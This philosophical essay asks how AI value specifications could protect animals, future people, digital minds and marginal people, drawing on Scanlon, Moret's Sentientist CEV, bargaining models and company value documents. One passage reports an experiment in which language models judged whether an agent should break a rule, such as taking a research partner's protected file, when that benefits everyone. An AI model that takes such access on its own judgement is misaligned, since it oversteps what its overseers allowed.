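A hen can't object to a principle, so Scanlon considers an imagined trustee who objects on its behalf. The trustee asks how the principle would affect the hen's own good, for example by causing it pain. Only a being with a good of its own can have a trustee, so the unconscious grid program wouldn't have one. Scanlon doesn't insist that every animal should have a trustee. He also considers the view that people have reason to prevent an animal's pain without owing the animal a justification.

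Suppose that C will starve without 10 units. C's trustee can object to a division of 60, 60 and 0 because C would die. A and B can object to 55, 55 and 10 only on the grounds that each would lose 5 of its 60 units. C's objection is much stronger, so A and B can't justify keeping everything, and they would still be wrong to do so if they could ignore the trustee. This argument depends on C's need, which made no difference in the Nash formula, where C's share came from a veto.

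Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time, so a million copies of a digital mind don't have a stronger objection than one copy. This stops people from winning an argument by making more copies, but some readers will find it hard to accept that a million starving beings count for no more than one.

Trustees for future people face another difficulty, because a different energy policy would lead to different people being born. Those who suffer from a bad policy may owe their existence to it, so a trustee can't say that it made them worse off than they would have been. The trustee could still object on behalf of whoever is alive in 2200, because a ruined harvest is bad for them whoever they are.

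Some philosophers have suggested a similar role for actual representatives. Silvers and Francis (2005) argue in *Justice through trust* that we should think of the social contract as a process of building trust instead of a bargain, so that it no longer shuts out disabled people. Unlike Scanlon's imaginary trustee, however, an actual representative can be lazy or disloyal.

The premises differ in what they require of the parties at issue.

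| Premise | Animals | Future people | Digital minds | Marginal people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People owe fair shares to those who reciprocate if able | Probably excluded | Doubtful, because they can't yet reciprocate | Included if they can recognise others as equals | Included |
| Sentient beings should be able to live their characteristic lives | Included if sentient | Less clear, because Nussbaum focuses on existing creatures | Unclear for new designs | Included |
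| Principles should be acceptable from behind a veil | Included only if listed | Included only if listed | Included only if listed | Included if listed as full members |
| Trustees could not reasonably reject the principles | Included if they have trustees | Included | Included if they have a good of their own | Included, and most can object for themselves |

### Asking people to act outside their values

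A moral anti-realist may object to all of these premises. When Adrià Moret proposed including sentient animals in CEV, a critic replied that it makes no sense to ask people to act outside their values without giving them an instrumental reason, one that serves a goal they already have. If a mob controls the AI and its members wouldn't care about outsiders even after full reflection, the critic thinks there is nothing left to appeal to.

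Moret replied that people can argue fruitfully about right and wrong without settling what morality is, just as physicists can learn about the world without a complete theory of knowledge. He is undecided about moral realism himself. He also pointed out that the critic's principle, that builders have reason to include only those who are useful to them, implies that a laboratory expecting to succeed alone should include only its own staff. Moret finds this implausible. The critic answered that some people accept this conclusion, but preferred to include all humans for fear that a narrower boundary might shift.

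Moret's first reply won't persuade someone who thinks moral arguments aren't about anything. His second will persuade only people who think the laboratory would be doing wrong, but most readers probably think it would be, even if it were certain to succeed. Those readers already accept a reason for inclusion that doesn't depend on power, so if they think it applies only to humans, they have to explain why.

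The phrase "outside their values" is also ambiguous. Many people hate cruelty but have never thought much about hens. Someone who shows them the inside of a cage, or points out that their reasons for protecting a dog apply equally to a pig, isn't giving them an instrumental reason or asking them to act against their values. The critic could say that CEV would account for this, since extrapolated people would know about the cages. But other people are pressing for what they want before anyone builds the AI, and those who care about hens have no special duty to wait.

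Expressivists have a more direct answer. They think that someone who calls cruel farming wrong is expressing opposition to it, not describing a moral fact. An expressivist can care about hens for their own sake, refuse to work on an AI that ignores them, and urge others to do the same. The critic's view allows this, because caring about hens is one of the expressivist's own values.

This attitude can also apply to situations where nobody shares it. The expressivist Simon Blackburn has argued that people can condemn cruelty even in an imagined world where they approve of it. Likewise, an anti-realist can want an AI to protect hens even if extrapolated humanity turns out not to care about them. So a person doesn't have to believe in moral facts to want a safeguard that CEV might not provide.

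The critic is right that this gives an indifferent person no reason to start caring. Moral realists have much the same practical problem, since an indifferent person can ignore a moral fact too. But an expressivist can still insist that others stop the cruelty without being compensated for stopping, and can judge an agreement by whether the cruelty stops.

### "Don't be a jerk" as a premise

Yudkowsky often relies on a less philosophical premise, that the builders of an AI shouldn't be jerks. He uses it to answer people who think every choice of values is equally selfish. A builder who likes volcano lairs and has the AI give everyone one is being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one, even though he isn't being selfish. A builder whose AI granted people's foolish wishes literally, and let them hurt themselves, would be a jerk too. Yudkowsky thinks that doing what everyone would agree in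 wanting is about the least jerkish option. The premise is attractive because nearly everyone understands it, including people who don't believe in moral facts.

He applies it to young children and isolated tribes, and thinks it much more jerkish to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead. A critic asks why it isn't also jerkish to ignore powerless animals. If animals are left out because they don't protest, the critic replies that infants don't protest either. If they are left out because they might have horrible wishes, the critic points to people who want heretics to burn in hell forever. And if the builders should leave animals out because animals might not matter morally, the critic wonders how anyone knows that other people matter.

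The last comparison is a little unfair. Other people can describe their experiences, and their brains are very like one's own, so the evidence that they can suffer is better than the evidence that a bee can. But the evidence that a pig can suffer is also good, and a decent person who wasn't sure whether something could suffer would still avoid hurting it for a trivial reason.

Most people would call a man who kicks a dog for fun a jerk, whether or not the dog has an owner. This is evidence against a defender's possible reply that "jerk" describes only how people treat other people. That restriction might also exclude Emma, depending on whether an emulation counts as a person.

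One could also reply that you can be a jerk only to those who might resent it and withdraw their help. This would explain why animals don't count, but it turns the premise back into the coalition argument. An isolated tribe that never hears about the AI can't withdraw anything, so the premise would no longer cover the tribe either.

Yudkowsky is partly concerned for humans who don't care about animals. If the builders impose protection for hens because some people want it, they may be jerks to Alice, who doesn't want it. This is a good argument against volcano lairs, where only human wishes are at stake. But if it is possible to be a jerk to a hen, the builders have to weigh Alice's loss against the hen's suffering, because counting only Alice's objection assumes that the hen doesn't matter.

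The most convincing answer distinguishes having a vote from receiving consideration. Yudkowsky notes that builders may care about others' welfare without extrapolating their wishes. Failing to consult a hen about the future of the universe isn't rude, but keeping it in a tiny cage to make eggs slightly cheaper is inconsiderate. On this answer, the premise covers animals but requires decent treatment for them rather than a vote. It also requires more of the builders than CEV does.

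The critic finds only one of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive, the one about avoiding a fight over who rules the world. Builders who insist on including animals might lose to a rival who ignores animals, which could leave the animals worse off. Even someone who cares mainly about animals could accept this as a reason to drop a demand that would drive away the builders' allies, though it doesn't justify dropping protections those allies would tolerate.

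## Choosing a form of protection and checking it

Builders who accept a moral reason to protect C still have to decide what to write into the AI. They could give C a say or appoint a proxy (a person or procedure that represents C). They could set a floor, a minimum that C gets before the others bargain. They could have the AI give some weight to C's welfare in its decisions, or they could leave the matter to a later and perhaps wiser decision. How much A and B give up depends on the option, so allies who would reject one might tolerate another.

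### What each form gives C

In the running example, C gets nothing from the bare bargain, 5.45 units if B cares about it a little, and 26.67 if it has a seat with a veto. The builders can set a floor at any level. Suppose they reserve 12 of the 120 units for C, and A and B bargain over the other 108. A and B would still get 20 each from a fight, so a deal gives them 68 more units in total than fighting would. They split this gain equally, adding 34 to each bloc's 20, and get 54 each.

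A welfare weight works differently, because the AI divides the total itself. Suppose it maximises ln *a* + ln *b* + 0.2 ln *c*, so that C's welfare counts a fifth as much as each bloc's. Shares are then proportional to weights, so C gets 0.2/2.2 of the total, or 10.91 units, and each bloc gets 54.55.

| Form | Who speaks for C | A's and B's units | C's units | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
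| Bare bargain | Nobody | 60 and 60 | 0 | It gives C nothing to begin with |
| Sympathy | B | 60 and 54.55 | 5.45 | B stops caring |
| Weight of 0.2 | Nobody, but the AI estimates C's welfare | 54.55 each | 10.91 | The estimate is wrong, or C's numbers grow |
| Floor of 12 | Nobody, once the builders have set it | 54 each | 12 | A and B drop it, or C needs more |
| Seat with a veto | C | 46.67 each | 26.67 | C can't use it |
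| Proxy with a veto | The proxy | 46.67 each | 26.67 | A and B choose or bribe the proxy |
| Later decision | Whoever decides later | 60 each for now | 0 for now | Only A and B take part in the decision |

Of these protections, the weight is the most sensitive to how many beings C contains. If C contained 20 beings, each with a weight of 0.2, together they would count for twice as much as the two blocs combined. They would get 80 units and leave A and B with 20 each, which is no better for the blocs than a fight. Anyone who could copy a digital mind could use this rule to take other people's shares. A limit on C's total weight would prevent this, but each member of C would then get less as the group grew.

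A and B lose as much to a proxy with a veto as they would if C had a seat. Together they would give up as much as 26.67 units to be rid of the proxy, so they could offer it a large bribe to accept a bad deal for C. A proxy is therefore safer if the blocs can't appoint, pay or dismiss it. Even an honest proxy may misjudge what C wants. The blocs lose almost nothing to a proxy who can only advise, but they can ignore its advice.

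A floor suits parties whose needs people understand fairly well. An inspector can check whether a hen has enough food and space, but setting a floor for a digital mind of a new design is much harder. The floor should also be a share of the total instead of a fixed amount. If AI made everyone a thousand times richer, a floor set at a tenth of the total would rise from 12 units to 12,000, while a fixed floor would stay at 12.

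### What keeps the floor in place

A and B would each gain 6 units by dropping the floor, and C can't stop them. Requiring both A and B to agree to any change doesn't protect C, because both want this one.

B's sympathy for C helps a little. Suppose B again gives C's share a tenth of the weight it gives its own. B prefers the floor to helping C on its own, because A contributes half. B also prefers any floor up to about 27 units to no floor. C might seem safe if dropping the floor requires B's consent.

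But A can offer B 4 units to drop it. A then has 56 units instead of 54, and B has 64, of which it keeps 58.18 and gives C 5.82. B slightly prefers this to keeping 54 while C gets 12, so the two blocs make the deal and C loses more than half of its share. B does care about C, but it will trade away that preference, like any other, for a large enough gain.

The floor is more secure if B thinks it owes C the 12 units and won't trade them away, but that is a moral commitment, which the coalition argument can't provide. Outsiders could also protect the floor by making each bloc lose more than 6 units if it were removed. For example, voters might punish a government that dropped it, or engineers might refuse to work on the AI. A and B would then have a strategic reason to keep the floor, for as long as the outsiders cared about C and had enough power to impose those losses.

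The builders could instead fix the floor in the AI's values before A and B can bargain it away. The blocs would still get 54 units each, far more than the 20 they would get from a fight. But a rival project could offer them 60 each by leaving C out. The floor is therefore more likely to survive if all the leading projects adopt one, and if a project would lose more by dropping it than it would gain in support.

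### Sentientist CEV

Moret's Sentientist CEV is the most ambitious proposal for giving animals and digital minds a say. The AI would try to do what all present and future sentient beings would agree on if they had much longer to think in better conditions. For a squirrel, it would build a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, without altering the animal's brain, and work out what that modeled mind would want if it knew more and reasoned better.

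Moret argues mainly by analogy with "CEO-CEV", which would extrapolate only the head of the company that builds the AI, and "men-CEV", which would extrapolate only men. The chief executive might decide on reflection to care about everybody equally, but most people would still reject CEO-CEV because he might not, and everyone else would then suffer. Moret thinks ordinary CEV exposes animals to the same kind of risk, and to a greater degree, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already make huge numbers of farmed animals suffer for the sake of taste.

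He also thinks the worst outcomes are more likely to affect non-humans. People might spread wildlife to other planets, or run simulations that contain suffering minds. Digital minds could be easy to copy, and wild animals breed without anyone's help, whereas a large population of suffering humans would try to resist or escape. Suffering is also harder to detect in an insect or a program. This is all speculative, but his argument requires only that the chance be too large to ignore.

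The analogy is strong against people who reject CEO-CEV because of its likely results, but weaker against those who reject it because adults are entitled to a say in who governs them. Someone with the second objection could want the AI to protect hens while denying that hens have any such entitlement.

Yudkowsky worried that animals' extrapolated wishes might be alien or violent. Moret replies that the victims' wishes would count too. Few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape extreme pain, and a future with suffering on a vast scale would have vast numbers of victims, so predators' wishes wouldn't prevail. This is a good answer to the worry about violent wishes, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about alien ones. If every sentient being had an equal say, humans would be a tiny minority, and the result might hurt nobody but contain little that humans value.

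The boundary is also unclear. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since some chance of harm is worse than none. But it's unclear whether "negligible" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and many insects and computer programs may fall between the two. Yudkowsky's boundary of living humans is simpler, but Moret rightly answers that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. Still, an unclear boundary is a practical problem for a coalition that needs to agree quickly, because each member can argue for the threshold that suits it.

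Future beings would join as they came into existence, so at any moment the AI would follow the extrapolated wishes of everyone then alive. Moret rejects having the AI please whoever will exist after it acts, because it could then create enormous numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Under his rule, the AI could create those minds only if existing beings wanted it to.

This rule protects future beings from suffering that the AI can still stop once they exist, but it does less to prevent irreversible damage. In Arrhenius's cornfield example, someone born in 2060 would get a say forty years too late to stop people using the fertiliser. The rule also wouldn't stop a company from making a billion obedient copies of one mind just before the AI was switched on.

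Moret identifies three risks that could count against attempting Sentientist CEV in some circumstances. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them and then fail to detect that they were suffering. A sign error could make the AI pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted, which would be worse the more beings it took into account. And if powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, a campaign for Sentientist CEV might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

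### Leaving the question for later

Some defenders of CEV agree that how to treat animals is an important and difficult question, and give that as a reason to postpone it. They argue that a superintelligent AI running CEV would answer it far better than people can now, and that the universe will last a long time.

However, the later answer depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If it extrapolates only those of humans, other beings will become sources of values only if the extrapolated humans choose to promote them. Following Seth Baum, Moret argues that builders can't leave certain choices to the AI, including whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them, because the AI needs these answers before it can start.

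The extrapolated humans would also have something to lose. If the wiser versions of A and B decide that C should get 12 units, those units will come out of their own holdings. Knowing more might make them fairer, but it might just make them better at getting what they want.

The animal advocacy organisation Anima International discusses this problem in a newsletter post about what an animal-friendly AI should be aligned to. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would reach the same moral truth, tying an AI to today's conclusions could do great harm. If not, there is no reason to expect a more intelligent AI to treat animals better. The organisation leans towards the second possibility, because many highly intelligent people who believe in fairness give animals almost no weight. This evidence isn't conclusive, since those people may never have thought about animals for long, but it makes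 relying on intelligence alone risky.

The post recommends fixing broad values now and leaving the details to later AIs. Its suggested degrees of confidence show roughly where the line might go:

- 98% that an AI should treat animals as sentient and use the best evidence about how much they can feel
- 85% that it should work to reduce the suffering and increase the happiness of sentient minds
- 70% that it should work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research
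- 55% for a technical claim about how the capacity for welfare grows with the number of neurons

The details are uncertain. One estimate cited in the post puts a human's capacity for welfare at between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's, so a builder who wrote an exact welfare weight for hens into an AI today would mostly be guessing.

Anima International therefore looks for the smallest set of values that would reliably lead to a good future for animals. It suggests that an AI should extend compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever that being is made of. This would also cover digital minds, so advocates for both groups could work together, and a short, general principle is easier for AI companies to accept. But "compassion" is vague, and an AI might think a slightly larger cage was compassionate enough.

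Builders also can't give today's models moral beliefs with exact degrees of confidence. The post suggests training models on many practical cases with fairly clear answers. For example, an AI that buys food for a company should choose eggs from better-treated hens if the extra cost is reasonable. A team that tested current models found that most call animal welfare important when asked. The models differ more in whether they notice it when a request doesn't mention it, and they differ the most in whether they stand by it when it conflicts with something else or the user objects. Training on users' ratings could make models worse at both, since people who ask for dinner ideas may not want to hear about hens. No one knows whether a model trained to buy better eggs would also give a good answer about using genetic engineering to end predation.

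Another way to avoid making a mistake permanent is to divide authority among several bodies. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, recommend many legitimate centres of oversight, with values that communities can adapt over time. One centre's error would then do less damage, and others could learn from it. But if the people in every centre benefit from cheap eggs, hens could go unprotected in all of them. The paper's goal of "human and ecological flourishing" is wider than human welfare, though an ecosystem can flourish while many of the animals in it suffer.

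Deferral makes most sense for questions where waiting does no permanent harm. The builders can wait to decide how many shrimps matter as much as one pig, provided that nobody does anything irreversible that depends on the answer. But they need to decide now whether C gets enough to live on, because without a floor, C may already be dead by the time they learn that C matters. If they set a floor of 12 and later learn that C has no interests, A and B will only have gone without 6 units each for a while. The best compromise is probably to set a modest floor now and create a process that can add new sources of values later, without leaving that choice entirely to the existing sources.

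### Simulated negotiations

An AI could also ask, case by case, what everyone affected would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a goal for AI alignment. Gathering everyone for a real negotiation is usually impossible, so the AI would use substitutes that take fewer resources. It might follow a rule that people have already agreed on or simulate the negotiation, depending on how unusual the case is and how much is at stake.

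One proposal is to measure the quality of an agreement by the Nash product of all the affected agents' gains. The AI would pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources that method uses. A resource-intensive simulation is worthwhile if what it reveals about people's interests improves the agreement by more than this penalty.

To illustrate the idea, the researchers gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent might need a protected file that belongs to a research partner nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did poorly on these harder cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first had high accuracy and wrote a moderate amount.

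"Right" here means the model agreed with answers the researchers had written. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but not that they would notice a party the researchers had overlooked.

The AI's choice can depend heavily on who is on the list. Suppose an AI is choosing an egg supplier for a canteen. With eggs from caged hens, the canteen gains 6 and the farmer gains 4. With free-range eggs, the canteen gains 5 and the farmer still gains 4. The products of these gains are 24 and 20, so the AI buys eggs from caged hens. If the list also includes the hens, and they gain 1 in cages and 5 outdoors, the products become 24 and 100, so the AI buys free-range eggs.

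The hens' numbers also depend on what would happen to them without a contract. If the farmer would never have bred them, it is unclear what their gain should be measured against. If they would be worse off in cages than without a contract, their gain is negative. The AI has to rule out such deals before multiplying, because two groups' negative gains would give a positive product.

Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each does better than it would with its best alternative. That describes A and B, who need each other's agreement. But the formula Levine and colleagues use includes every *affected* agent, and C is affected even though nobody needs its agreement. Listing C therefore means choosing to count its interests, and whoever does so should state the moral premise behind that choice.

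The same question comes up in their other suggestions. One is to have an AI debater represent each stakeholder and a human committee accept or reject the result. A debater could argue tirelessly for hens, but only if somebody assigned them one, and the committee could still reject a deal because it made eggs more expensive. Another suggestion is to give everyone's welfare equal weight by default, which doesn't settle who counts as "everyone".

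### What AI companies have written

Two leading companies have published documents describing the values they want their models to have. Readers can apply the harmless-and-useless test to the reasons the companies give.

In its announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. The company says it cares about Claude's wellbeing "for Claude's own sake", which is a moral reason, and also because wellbeing may affect Claude's judgement and safety. The second reason is strategic, because it would no longer apply if Claude's wellbeing had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the text but did not give them the power to veto it.

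The announcement doesn't mention animals, future people or minorities, but it is a short summary, so this doesn't show that the constitution leaves them out. Anthropic does say in the announcement that Claude should act on good values and avoid harm, which could cover all three groups.

Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical values, because training may have given it mistaken ones. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes any protection for C less secure. If Claude cared about hens and its overseers decided that it shouldn't, Claude wouldn't undermine their efforts to correct it, so the protection would last only as long as they wanted it to.

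OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

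These definitions don't name animals, future people, AI systems or minorities. "Foreseeable consequences" could include a harvest that fails in 2080, and "those affected" could include hens and refugees. If the phrases do cover these groups, they do so for a moral reason, because a being can be affected without having any power. But two of the five values are explicitly about humans, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so a reader could easily limit "those affected" to people.

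The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave both kinds of reason. Its aims included preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The first aim covers a stateless refugee, however weak, while the second does so only if someone might sue or complain on the refugee's behalf. That version also called human safety and human rights paramount, which is a moral reason to protect politically marginal people but not animals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically similar to the old one.

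*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, so the models aren't meant to act on C's behalf on their own initiative. This reduces the risk that a model will act on a mistaken idea of what is good for people. It also means that C's protection depends mainly on the limits OpenAI sets and on what developers and users ask for.

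Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. The same problem would arise if a document mentioned animals only in examples where protecting them required no sacrifice from the user.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can use the following steps on a company's document, a treaty or an essay about AI values.

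1. List everyone the AI could affect, and mark those who could help or obstruct the project.
2. Apply the harmless-and-useless test to each reason for including a party. If no moral reason remains, expect the protection to end when the party loses its leverage.
3. Replace words such as "everyone", "others" and "stakeholders" with "hens", "people born in 2100", "Emma" and "a stateless refugee". See whether the author would still accept the sentence.
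4. Identify the form of protection. If it is a proxy, find out who appoints and pays the proxy. If it is a weight or a seat, work out what happens when the party's numbers double.
5. Calculate what each bargainer would gain by dropping the protection, and name whoever would stop them.
6. For anything left until later, ask whose wishes will decide it and what harm could become permanent in the meantime.
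7. Look for an example in which protecting the party costs the user or the company something. If there isn't one, write one and test the model on it.
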